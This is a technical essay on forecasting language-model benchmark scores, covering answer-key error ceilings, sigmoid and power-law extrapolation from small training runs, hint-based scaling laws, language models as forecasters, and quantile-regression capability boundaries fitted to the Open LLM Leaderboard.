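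Pimpale and colleagues fix the ceiling at 1 for every benchmark except RE-Bench, which tests AI agents on machine-learning research engineering and allows scores above 1. For RE-Bench, they set the ceiling at 1.67, the average of its developers' estimates of the best achievable score on each task. The ceiling matters because they wanted to forecast when agents would reach a score of 1. A curve with a ceiling of 1 never reaches that score, while a curve with a ceiling of 1.67 reaches it 60% of the way up, where progress is still fast.

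Before fitting its capability index, Epoch AI rescales benchmark scores so that a score at the guessing rate becomes 0 and, if it knows the benchmark's error rate, the highest score the errors allow becomes 1. The largest correction it describes is for the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems. Epoch AI puts the error rate at 43% in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and 40% in Tier 4, the hardest problems, so the ceilings are 57% and 60%.

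The assumed ceiling affects how much further a score can be expected to rise. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first version of Tiers 1–3. If the ceiling is 100%, that score is at the middle of the curve, and a further gain of 1.55 logits (the LLaMA slope for ten times the compute) would raise it to 82%. If the ceiling is 57%, the score is already 88% of the maximum, and the same gain would raise it only to 55%.

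### How errors in the answer key limit scores

Suppose that a share $e$ of the questions have a wrong answer in the key. Let $q$ be the share of sound questions that a model gets right, and $r$ the share of faulty questions on which its answer happens to match the key. Its score is

$$A = (1-e)\,q + e\,r.$$

A perfect solver has $q = 1$ and $r = 0$, because its correct answers never match the wrong keys. If 6% of the keys are wrong, it scores 94%. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25% whether the keys are right or wrong, so wrong keys lower the ceiling without moving the floor. On the questions with wrong keys, a model's score falls from 25% towards zero as the model improves.

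The limit of $1-e$ applies only to a model that answers correctly. A model that has learned the key's mistakes can match every wrong key ($r = 1$) and score 100%. This can happen if the answers leaked into its training data, or if the question writer made a common mistake that also appears in ordinary text. To score 97% on a test where 6% of the keys are wrong, a model has to match at least half of the wrong keys. A score that high is a reason to suspect leaked answers or an overestimated error rate.

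Many flawed questions don't have a plainly wrong answer key. If a question has two defensible answers, a perfect solver may choose the one in the key about half the time. If 6% of a benchmark's questions were ambiguous in this way, its ceiling would be about 97%, rather than the 94% it would be if those questions had wrong keys. Tests in programming benchmarks can also be so strict that they reject correct solutions, as OpenAI found for many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited.

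### Measured error rates

Early estimates of a benchmark's error rate can be far off, as happened with FrontierMath. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, an earlier second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, or about 6%. The standard 95% confidence interval for that sample runs from less than 1% to 19%. The true rate turned out to be more than twice the top of that range, so an unlucky sample is an unlikely explanation, and the reviewers probably missed errors.

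Epoch AI found most of the errors only in 2026. In May, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). Human reviewers then went through the set, and on 12 June Epoch AI released a version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

Individual models had already lost points to such errors. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI found two faulty problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro and that the model deserved credit for both. Three other models or settings had each missed credit for one. Tier 4 had only 48 non-public problems at the time, so each was worth about 2 points.

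The known error rate for MMLU is much lower. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on an audit by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63, although the models' answer was also wrong in two.

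Unanimous disagreement is a reliable sign of a wrong key, but it misses most wrong keys. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had corrected 85 keys among the questions, and all 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those (40%). If the method catches 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 it caught imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions, which would put the ceiling at about 97%. The true total is probably higher, because expert review and model disagreement are likely to catch the same obvious mistakes, and this count leaves out questions that are merely ambiguous.

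Setting the ceiling at 97% lowers the LLaMA forecast for Llama-3-70B from 89.7% to 88.1%. By this estimate, wrong answer keys account for less than 2 points of the original forecast's 10-point error.

*From Small to Large*, a November 2026 study of medical reasoning, shows where answer-key errors tend to be. In its audit, Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models missed, and 60 random questions that all twelve got right. Claude answered each question before judging the published key, without seeing the models' answers. When it flagged a key, a second reviewer was instructed to defend that key, and the flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected it. Of 136 flags, 125 stood.

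Errors were much more common in questions where many models agreed on an answer other than the key's. Reviewers confirmed errors in 59 of the 94 unsolved questions where at least eight models did so (63%), but in only 60 of the 445 flagged questions on which the leading models disagreed (13%). Most of those 60 errors were mild, as 39 questions were ambiguous, 15 had an equally good alternative answer, and only 6 had a wrong or outdated key.

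Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points and left the ranking almost unchanged. Errors like these may therefore bias score forecasts even if they have little effect on comparisons between models. However, the auditor is itself a language model and may make some of the same mistakes as the models it was checking.

The way developers choose questions can also raise a benchmark's error rate. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that questions for this very hard academic test went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed them. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. A question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the submissions had wrong keys, those questions would make up about 16% of the ones that reached reviewers.

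The developers removed errors that the public reported in a bug bounty programme, which ended in March 2025, and settled on 2,500 questions. They have kept correcting a separate version, HLE-Rolling, and intend for researchers to switch to it when leading models reach what Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling" of the original. HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Both the corrections and the replacements can change scores, so a forecaster shouldn't put results from the two versions on one curve.

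### A HellaSwag curve that overshot

A curve can level off early even if the answer key is perfect. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested sigmoid forecasts on pretraining checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B. They fitted accuracy against the logarithm of training steps up to step 80,000, then predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many.

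On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the sigmoid fitted the early scores well but overshot the final one by about 11 points. The RMSE of 0.11 is the size of that single miss, because the test used only one final checkpoint. Across ten benchmarks, the forecasts missed by an average of 5.5 points, with individual misses ranging from almost nothing on OpenBookQA to 13 points on CommonsenseQA. The curve for Winogrande ended slightly too low.

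Patel and colleagues attribute the misses to using a predictor unrelated to the task. They got within 0.3 points on HellaSwag when they instead fitted accuracy to how often the model ranked the next token of a worked solution among its five most likely choices. The model's fixed size may also have contributed to the misses. In the loss formula from the first section, more training data shrinks the data term but not the model-size term. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore levels off below the benchmark's ceiling however long it trains, and its first 80,000 steps give little indication of where.

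This makes the result weaker evidence about curves fitted to models of increasing size, where the size term shrinks too.

### What a forecaster can do

The most direct way to estimate the ceiling is to audit some of the questions for errors. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate if the auditors catch the errors, but a small sample leaves a wide range. If they find 5 errors in 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Checking the questions that strong models miss finds more errors for the same effort, but a forecaster can't apply the error rate among those questions to the whole benchmark. Without an audit, a forecaster can at least use the best credible score so far as a lower limit for the ceiling.

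After an audit, the forecaster should recompute the old scores on the corrected questions if the individual answers are available. If only total scores are available, rescaling them, as Epoch AI does, is a reasonable substitute. When Epoch AI has results for a model on both versions of FrontierMath, it uses only the results from the newer version.

The forecast should include any remaining uncertainty about the ceiling. For Llama-3-70B, the LLaMA curve gives 87.0% with a ceiling of 95%, 88.1% with 97% and 89.7% with 100%. Publishing all three, with a probability for each ceiling, shows readers how much the forecast depends on the assumed ceiling. The forecaster can then drop a ceiling if a later model scores above it with no sign of leaked answers.

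It also helps to express forecast errors in logits, because adding and subtracting a fixed number of points can produce impossible scores. The compute-based forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues backtested had a typical error of about 10 points. Applying that error to a forecast of 88.1% gives a range of 78% to 98%, which goes past a 97% ceiling. If past errors were typically 0.5 logits, the range would be 83.4% to 91.3%, which extends further below the forecast than above it, as it should where the curve is flattening.

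Very close to the ceiling, logits become unreliable for the same reason as near the guessing rate. With a 97% ceiling, a rise in accuracy from 95% to 96% changes the logit by 0.71, so luck on a few questions can look like a large gain in capability. The forecaster has to allow for sampling error separately or fit the accuracies directly.

A sensible time to stop using a benchmark is when the gap between the best scores and the ceiling is no larger than the uncertainty about the ceiling. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that nearly half showed signs of saturation, the point at which the leading models score too close to the top to tell apart. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*,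 its description of its methods. Its current index uses HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam. The drawback of a harder test for forecasters is that most existing models will score in the lower half of the new curve, where the data barely constrain the ceiling.

Old benchmarks may still be useful if the forecaster has the models' full answers, not just their scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested this using only questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions to judge which came from the more capable model. These judgments predicted performance on harder questions with about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that assigned every new model the average capability of the earlier ones. The method was less reliable in mathematics and science, where it failed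 to beat the baseline in four of ten periods. Language models from late 2024, when used as judges, also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

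## Forecasting a large model from the developer's own small runs

Unlike outsiders, a developer planning a large training run can train several small models on the same data with the same methods, test them and extend the trend. This removes much of the error that comes from comparing different developers' models, such as the 17-point miss for Falcon-180B on the LLaMA curve. But small runs are only worth doing if they use little compute, so the developer often has to extend the trend to hundreds or thousands of times the compute of the largest one.

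The small runs must also split their compute between model size and data as the large run will. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Meta tried several model sizes at each budget, fitted a parabola to their losses and took the lowest point as the best size. Extending the trend in these best sizes to the planned 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. Meta's benchmark forecast used only the best model at each budget.

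### Forecasting accuracy through the loss

Very small models often score close to guessing, so their accuracy is little help in estimating the trend. The two-step method gets around this with an intermediate quantity, which is like pretraining loss but covers only the benchmark's correct answers. This loss usually improves long before accuracy does.

The developer first fits this loss against compute and extends the line to the planned model. A sigmoid fitted to the same small models then converts loss into accuracy:

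$$A = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the floor, $a$ is the distance from floor to ceiling, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint and $k$ sets the steepness. Suppose a developer has three small models whose loss falls by 20% for every tenfold increase in compute, and their scores on a four-option test fit a sigmoid with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, $L_0 = 0.9$ and $k = 5$.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy |
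|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.50 | 28.6% |
| 10²¹ | 1.20 | 38.7% |
| 10²² | 0.96 | 56.9% |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 0.61 | 85.5% |

The smallest model scores less than 4 points above guessing, which could be luck on a short test, but its loss still helps determine the line. However, an error in the forecast loss also causes an error in the forecast accuracy. If the loss were 0.05 higher than forecast, accuracy would be about 3 points lower here, and nearly 5 points lower at the steepest part of the curve.

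*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* used this method to get the errors below 2 points on four tasks mentioned earlier. The method suits multiple-choice tests, where every question has a fixed correct answer whose probability one can measure. The choice of loss is less obvious when a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* points out.

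### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

OpenAI's best-known forecast concerned programs of this kind. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 predicted results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI skipped the loss and fitted a power law to the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

$$-\text{mean}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

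If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate on that problem is zero, which has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows only the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. OpenAI said the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast for the easiest group. OpenAI recorded the forecasts before training finished but published them with the results.

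Individual problems were less predictable than the average, and larger models did worse on some of them even as the average improved smoothly. The report also described a whole task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation failed. The task tests whether a model judges a bet by its expected value or by its actual outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Meta used the two-step method to forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, the set of science questions from the first section. It fitted the line from compute to loss using only the small runs, the largest of which had 1/3,800 of the flagship's compute. For the sigmoid from loss to accuracy, it added the older Llama 2 models. Llama-2-70B had about 1/45 of the flagship's compute, so this step required much less extrapolation. The forecast was only slightly too low, an impressive result for such a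 large extrapolation, but Meta showed it for only one benchmark.

Borrowing older models assumes that two models with the same loss on the correct answers get about the same accuracy, even though Llama 2 had a different data mix and split text into tokens differently. Some developers have little choice but to borrow. Marin, an open project for building language models, trained a series called Delphi with budgets up to 10²³ FLOP. The model page *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than that model's training. But the smaller Delphi models all scored at chance on the benchmarks, so they couldn't show how loss converts into benchmark scores. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marin had to fit that conversion to other developers' models.

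### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties*, by researchers at Apple, argues that the detour through the loss does more harm than good. They fitted a power law to the logarithm of accuracy itself:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is accuracy rescaled to remove the effect of guessing, as before. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers measured the guessing rate by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores.

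Solving for $Q$ gives another S-shaped curve, but an asymmetric one. It is steepest when the score is 37% of the way from floor to ceiling, compared with halfway for the ordinary sigmoid, and it approaches the ceiling more slowly than it leaves the floor.

The Apple researchers ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the curves to runs with at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct power law missed by an average of 1.5 points, a more flexible direct curve with a bend in it by 2.0, and two versions of the two-step method by 4.4 and 4.7. On ARC Challenge, the two-step sigmoid fitted the smaller runs better than the bent curve but extrapolated worse. The researchers blame errors that build up from one step to the next.

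The direct power law's errors also varied by benchmark, from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

The conditions of this comparison favoured the direct method. The researchers left out runs that scored close to chance, but the two-step method is most useful when most of the small models are that weak. The extrapolation was also only 6.7 times, much shorter than Meta's. A developer whose small models already score well above chance probably doesn't need the loss step, but the Apple results don't establish which method to use for an extrapolation of a thousand times.

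The asymmetric curve also works better in the LLaMA example. The table shows both curves applied to the same four models, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%.

| Model | Ordinary sigmoid | Power law in log accuracy | Actual MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 71.3% | 69.2% | 69.8% |
| Falcon-180B | 86.3% | 81.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89.7% | 84.1% | 79.2% |

The forecast error for Llama-3-70B shrinks from 10.5 points to 4.9 with the same ceiling. Three models whose scores were already public are weak evidence for choosing one curve over another, but the example shows that the assumed shape of the curve can matter as much as its assumed ceiling. Falcon-180B still scores more than 11 points below its forecast, as one would expect if the main problem is that it belongs to another model family.

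A second Apple formula treats parameters and tokens separately, like the loss formula in the first section but without the constant:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The researchers tested it on their largest runs and on their most overtrained models, which had 160 tokens per parameter, and its average error was 1.8 points. This version is more useful for a developer who plans to overtrain the large model.

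Each of these forecasts holds only for a particular training recipe. When the Apple researchers trained on general web text instead of a mix that included code and mathematics, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance. They also tested only pretrained models, so a developer would have to forecast the effect of post-training separately.

### How wrong answers spoil the forecast

The two-step method requires a stable relation between accuracy and the loss on the correct answers. This relation may not hold on a multiple-choice test because, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed, the score also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong answers. Two models can have the same loss on a question when only one of them gets it right.

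Schaeffer and colleagues measured these probabilities for models from five families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The probabilities of correct and wrong answers tended to rise together as compute increased, which makes sense if larger models get better at identifying plausible answers. But among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers could differ by many orders of magnitude.

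Averaging over a benchmark doesn't necessarily remove this problem. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another affects accuracy only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct answer, so the gains and losses may not cancel. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from those of a perfect answer, doesn't help much either, because it also depends on how probability is split among the wrong answers.

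Loss and accuracy can still be closely related within one recipe. In the Apple experiments, logistic curves based on several measures of loss each accounted for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. This suggests the probabilities of the wrong answers roughly tracked those of the correct ones, at least over the range of those runs. Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting each wrong answer's probability on each question separately, but they leave open whether anyone can extrapolate so many noisy trends accurately.

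### How often small runs show a usable trend

Lourie and colleagues used a demanding standard when they found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improve predictably (see the first section). To count as predictable, a task's score had to follow a straight line after a simple transformation, such as one that straightens an exponential curve relating error rate to loss.

They also found that changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse a comparison between two training sets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, they compared models trained on the RedPajama collection with models trained on C4, a collection of web pages. When the loss was measured on C4 text, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss, which made RedPajama look like the better training set. When the loss was measured on computer code, C4 looked better. On HellaSwag, the two training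 sets gave the same curve with one measure of loss and clearly different curves with the other.

This is a serious problem for a developer who is still choosing between training sets. It matters less once the developer has chosen, because every small run then uses the same training text and the same measure of loss.

Differences between test set-ups affect both. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two earlier studies, and three showed clearly different trends from one study to the other. CommonsenseQA was one, as the first section described. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models were too similar in loss, but the trend was visible in the other study, which covered a wider range of losses. A developer should therefore keep the question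 format the same for every model and check that the small runs span a wide enough range of losses before deciding that a benchmark is unpredictable.

The Apple results look much more encouraging partly because the researchers allowed an S-shaped curve and chose twelve popular benchmarks, whereas the 46 tasks included many from the large and varied BIG-Bench collection. The models tested on the 46 tasks were also small, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest runs used less than 10²² FLOP. Some of the trendless tasks may have been too hard for these models.

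The 39% describes one collection of tasks and models, so it isn't the chance that a given forecast will work. But the difference in standards can't be the whole explanation, because no rising curve will fit a task on which larger models do worse.

### Benchmarks that small models fail

Developers most want forecasts for hard benchmarks, where small models solve almost nothing. One solution is to give the small models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a single attempt will almost always fail, but a large sample of attempts can show that its pass rate isn't zero.

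Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, 2025) tested this with Pythia, a family of eight models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, and measured pass-at-$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. In a backtest on GSM8K, they fitted a power law in compute to the weaker models and predicted the largest model's score.

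The forecasts became useful once the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the fit needed models with about a thirtieth of the target's compute. With one attempt, the error then settled at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5%, an error of that size means a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

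The fitted curve also included a constant of about 2 for single attempts. Taken literally, this constant would cap the pass rate at $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, however much compute a developer used. Many later models score far above that on GSM8K, so the benchmark itself can't impose this cap. The constant probably reflects Pythia's training recipe or the narrow range of its scores.

They also predicted pass rates from the probability that a model gives to a correct written solution. The parameters of the fitted curve barely changed even when the data included only models with a 100,000th of the target's compute. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall than those from compute. A developer who hasn't trained the large model yet would also have to forecast this probability first, and so would be using the two-step method, with its errors.

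#### Following a worked solution

Patel and colleagues use worked solutions in more detail. Their proxy metrics measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert solution, written by a person or a stronger model. They combined ten measures, such as how high the model ranks the solution's next token, with eight ways of giving more weight to important tokens. They chose among the resulting 80 proxies by checking which extrapolated best within the early part of training.

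The 0.3-point error on HellaSwag described earlier was one of this method's best results. Its average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.5 for compute and 5.9 for ordinary loss. But on OpenBookQA the proxy was off by 6.9 points while the compute curve was almost exactly right, and on ARC Easy it was off by 4.9 points while ordinary loss was off by 0.1.

These forecasts all concern a single training run, so they are most relevant to a developer whose large run has already started. The developer would also have to extrapolate the proxy itself. Patel and colleagues did this across a roughly fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of the proxy's range. Whether the same proxies extrapolate from small models to large ones is still unknown.

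*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* also uses the probabilities of individual tokens, on the grounds that an average loss discards useful information. Its neural network, which beat sigmoid curves on 66 tasks, learns which patterns in those probabilities matter.

#### Giving the small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the benchmark easier until small models can solve some of it. They give a small model the beginning of a correct solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, and vary how much they reveal. In a third method, logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model influences each token the small model generates.

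Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and more help acts much like more compute. They therefore fit one curve to both:

$$A = \ell + (u-\ell)\,\sigma(\beta_1\log_{10}C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

Here $H$ is the level of help, $\ell$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid. The full version adds a flat minimum for models too weak to have started improving. If $\beta_1$ were 1.5 and $\beta_2$ were 6, raising $H$ by 0.5 would have the same effect as multiplying compute by 100. After fitting the curve to small models at every level of help, the forecaster sets $H$ to zero to predict the large model's score on the original benchmark.

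The main test used the Delphi series on GSM8K. Models trained with less than 10²² FLOP solve only 0.5–2% of the problems, and the model trained with 10²³ FLOP solves 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast that score to within 3 points by using logit mixing on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error by only a point.

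Across nine different sets of small models, the forecast's average error was 3.3 points. The average rose to 10.2 points when the forecast used only the original run at each budget instead of averaging runs with different random starting points. A developer using this method therefore has reason to repeat the small runs.

The teacher in this test was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the full solution. Without a teacher, the weaker Delphi models made little use of hints. Even after reading the whole solution, those below 10²² FLOP got at most 12% of the problems right. Forecasts from hidden words were too low and forecasts from partial solutions were too high, so van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the two. That worked well here, but the errors may not cancel on another benchmark.

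The averaged forecast also did well on released model families. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score near 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition. The true score was 12%, and the hinted forecast was 3 points off. Across all the families and benchmarks in the study, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

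These comparisons put the ordinary sigmoid at a disadvantage, because the main results leave out cases where every model in a family scored above zero, which give it the most information to fit. Delphi was the only series with a single consistent recipe, and it had only one model at the largest budget. Still, it was predicted to within 3 points across a thousandfold gap, using models that fail nearly every question, which is better than anything the other methods here have shown on a hard benchmark.

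### Language models as forecasters

A developer can also ask a language model for the forecast. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of the loss or reward curve from each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings, a description and some of its code, and asked them to predict the rest. These forecasts don't cover benchmark scores, and the developer has to start the run before getting one.

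Their skill score is 0 for a forecaster that does no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect one.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best method without a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning loss | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The language models had little advantage on smooth loss curves over a good curve-fitting program, which had no information about the experiment. Their advantage was larger on noisy reinforcement learning rewards. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%, so a developer's archive of small runs may be useful even when the runs don't form a neat series.

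Language models can also account for planned changes that haven't affected the loss curve yet, which a curve fitted to the early losses can't do. Zhao and colleagues trained small models with and without a code change that took effect only after the observed part of the run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

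Both models did worse at predicting the progress of AI research agents, where the curve shows the best score an agent has reached so far on its task. Across eight sources of such runs, neither model was more accurate than repeating the last observed value when it had only a single run to work from. These curves stay flat for long stretches, and the models repeatedly forecast gains that did not occur.

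## Forecasting the best attainable score for a given compute budget

After post-training, models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently. The data of Zhang and colleagues include 633 models built on Llama-3-8B, and a curve of average scores against compute predicts the same score for all of them. That prediction describes the middle of the group, which includes quick experiments and failed ones. A team setting a budget usually expects to do better, so it would get a more useful guide from the capability boundary described in the first section, which is the score that only 2% of post-trained models at a given compute exceed.

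The single best score at each level of compute is a less reliable measure because it depends on how many people tried. If 600 teams post-train one base model and 10 teams post-train another, the first will probably have the higher best score even if the two base models are equally good. A single odd model can also set the maximum. One model with "Benchmaxx" in its name, built on the very small Llama-3.2-1B, scored 83% on BBH (BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and 48% on the hardest level of MATH (Level 5). The next-best models with the same base reached 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not look into the cause, but a gap that large suggests leaked answers or tuning to the benchmarks.

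### Fitting the boundary

Ordinary regression treats misses above and below the curve alike, so the curve runs through the middle of the points. Quantile regression gives the two sides different weights. If $r$ is the residual, here the actual score minus the boundary, the pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(r)=\max\big(\tau r,\ (\tau-1)\,r\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.98. A model 5 points above the boundary then adds 4.9 points to the loss, while a model 5 points below adds only 0.1. The curve with the lowest total loss therefore lies above nearly all the models.

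The boundary settles at the 98th percentile because the two weights balance there. Raising it slightly adds 0.02 times the change to the loss for each model below it and subtracts 0.98 times the change for each model above it. With 1,000 models, these effects cancel when 980 are below and 20 are above, since 980 × 0.02 and 20 × 0.98 both equal 19.6.

The boundary has the same S-shaped formula as the curves with a floor and a ceiling in the earlier section. Zhang and colleagues estimate the floor and ceiling from the data and don't allow a negative slope, so the boundary cannot fall as compute rises.

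They also smooth the pinball loss's sharp corner at zero, which makes the loss easier to minimise but raises the curve slightly. On average, about 99.4% of the models fall on or below the fitted curves, so the boundary is closer to the 99th percentile than the 98th.

Zhang and colleagues test the boundary on new models using the pinball loss and the coverage error, which is the share of models at or below the boundary minus 98%. RMSE is unsuitable because nearly every model should fall below the boundary, some of them far below. If only 95% of new models are at or below the boundary, the coverage error is −3 percentage points, and 5% of models score above it instead of 2%. They calculate the coverage error separately for several ranges of compute, because a boundary that was too high for small models and too low for large ones could otherwise appear to have the right coverage.

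### Tests on later models

The main data come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. According to Kearns, it had results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks when it closed in March 2025. The leaderboard made every result public and permanent, to discourage people from reporting only their good ones. For about 3,660 of the models, the size $N$ and amount of training text $D$ are known, so $6ND$ estimates the compute used to train them.

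The six benchmarks are BBH, IFEval, MMLU-Pro, MATH Level 5, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning).

Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into four periods. The first ran to the end of June 2024, and the others were the next three quarters, ending in March 2025. They fitted boundaries to each of the first three periods and tested them on the period that followed. The table compares the sigmoid with three alternatives: a constant that ignores compute, a separate constant for each range of compute, and a spline, which is a flexible curve that can take almost any rising shape. The results are averages over the six benchmarks and three tests, and the calibration error is the absolute value of the coverage error.

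| Boundary | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Constant per compute range | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The sigmoid and the more complicated spline had almost the same pinball loss on later models. A forecast that ignored compute had a loss about 26% higher than the sigmoid's.

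A calibration error of 2.2% is weak evidence of a good fit, because only 2% of models are supposed to exceed the boundary. A useless boundary set at a score of 100% would have no models above it and a calibration error of exactly 2%, slightly better than the sigmoid's. The pinball loss does penalize such a boundary. If the models scored 40% on average, the useless boundary's loss would be about 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's.

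The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. The next table shows the share of models in each period that beat the sigmoid boundary from the previous period. A share well above 2% means the boundary was too low.

| Benchmark | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| MuSR | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| BBH | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
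| MMLU-Pro | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| IFEval | 8.7% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| MATH Level 5 | 7.0% | 3.2% | 5.1% |

The boundaries held for GPQA, MuSR, BBH and MMLU-Pro, though they were somewhat too high. The IFEval boundary was much too low in the first test but not in the last. Too many models scored above the MATH Level 5 boundary in every test. The errors also varied with compute. In one narrow range around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 17.5% of the models from early 2025 scored above the MATH boundary from the previous quarter.

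In all three tests, Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only on newer models whose compute was within the range of the older ones. The results therefore show how well a boundary holds up over the next three months within the same compute range. They don't show whether it holds at higher compute, which a developer would need to know when planning a model with ten times the compute of any in the data.

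The fitted slopes are a reason for caution about extrapolating to larger compute budgets. Zhang and colleagues add a small penalty for steep slopes when they fit the curves. Without it, the slope for BBH rises from 0.37 to 1.76, but the estimates at 10²⁴ FLOP change by no more than 2.5 points on any of the six benchmarks. Curves with such different slopes could give very different estimates at 10²⁶ FLOP.

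Zhang and colleagues did fit a boundary to leading closed models with known compute, using the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The sigmoid again fitted about as well as the spline, which suggests that the S-shape is also reasonable for larger models. But they fitted and compared the curves on the same models, so this isn't an out-of-sample test either.

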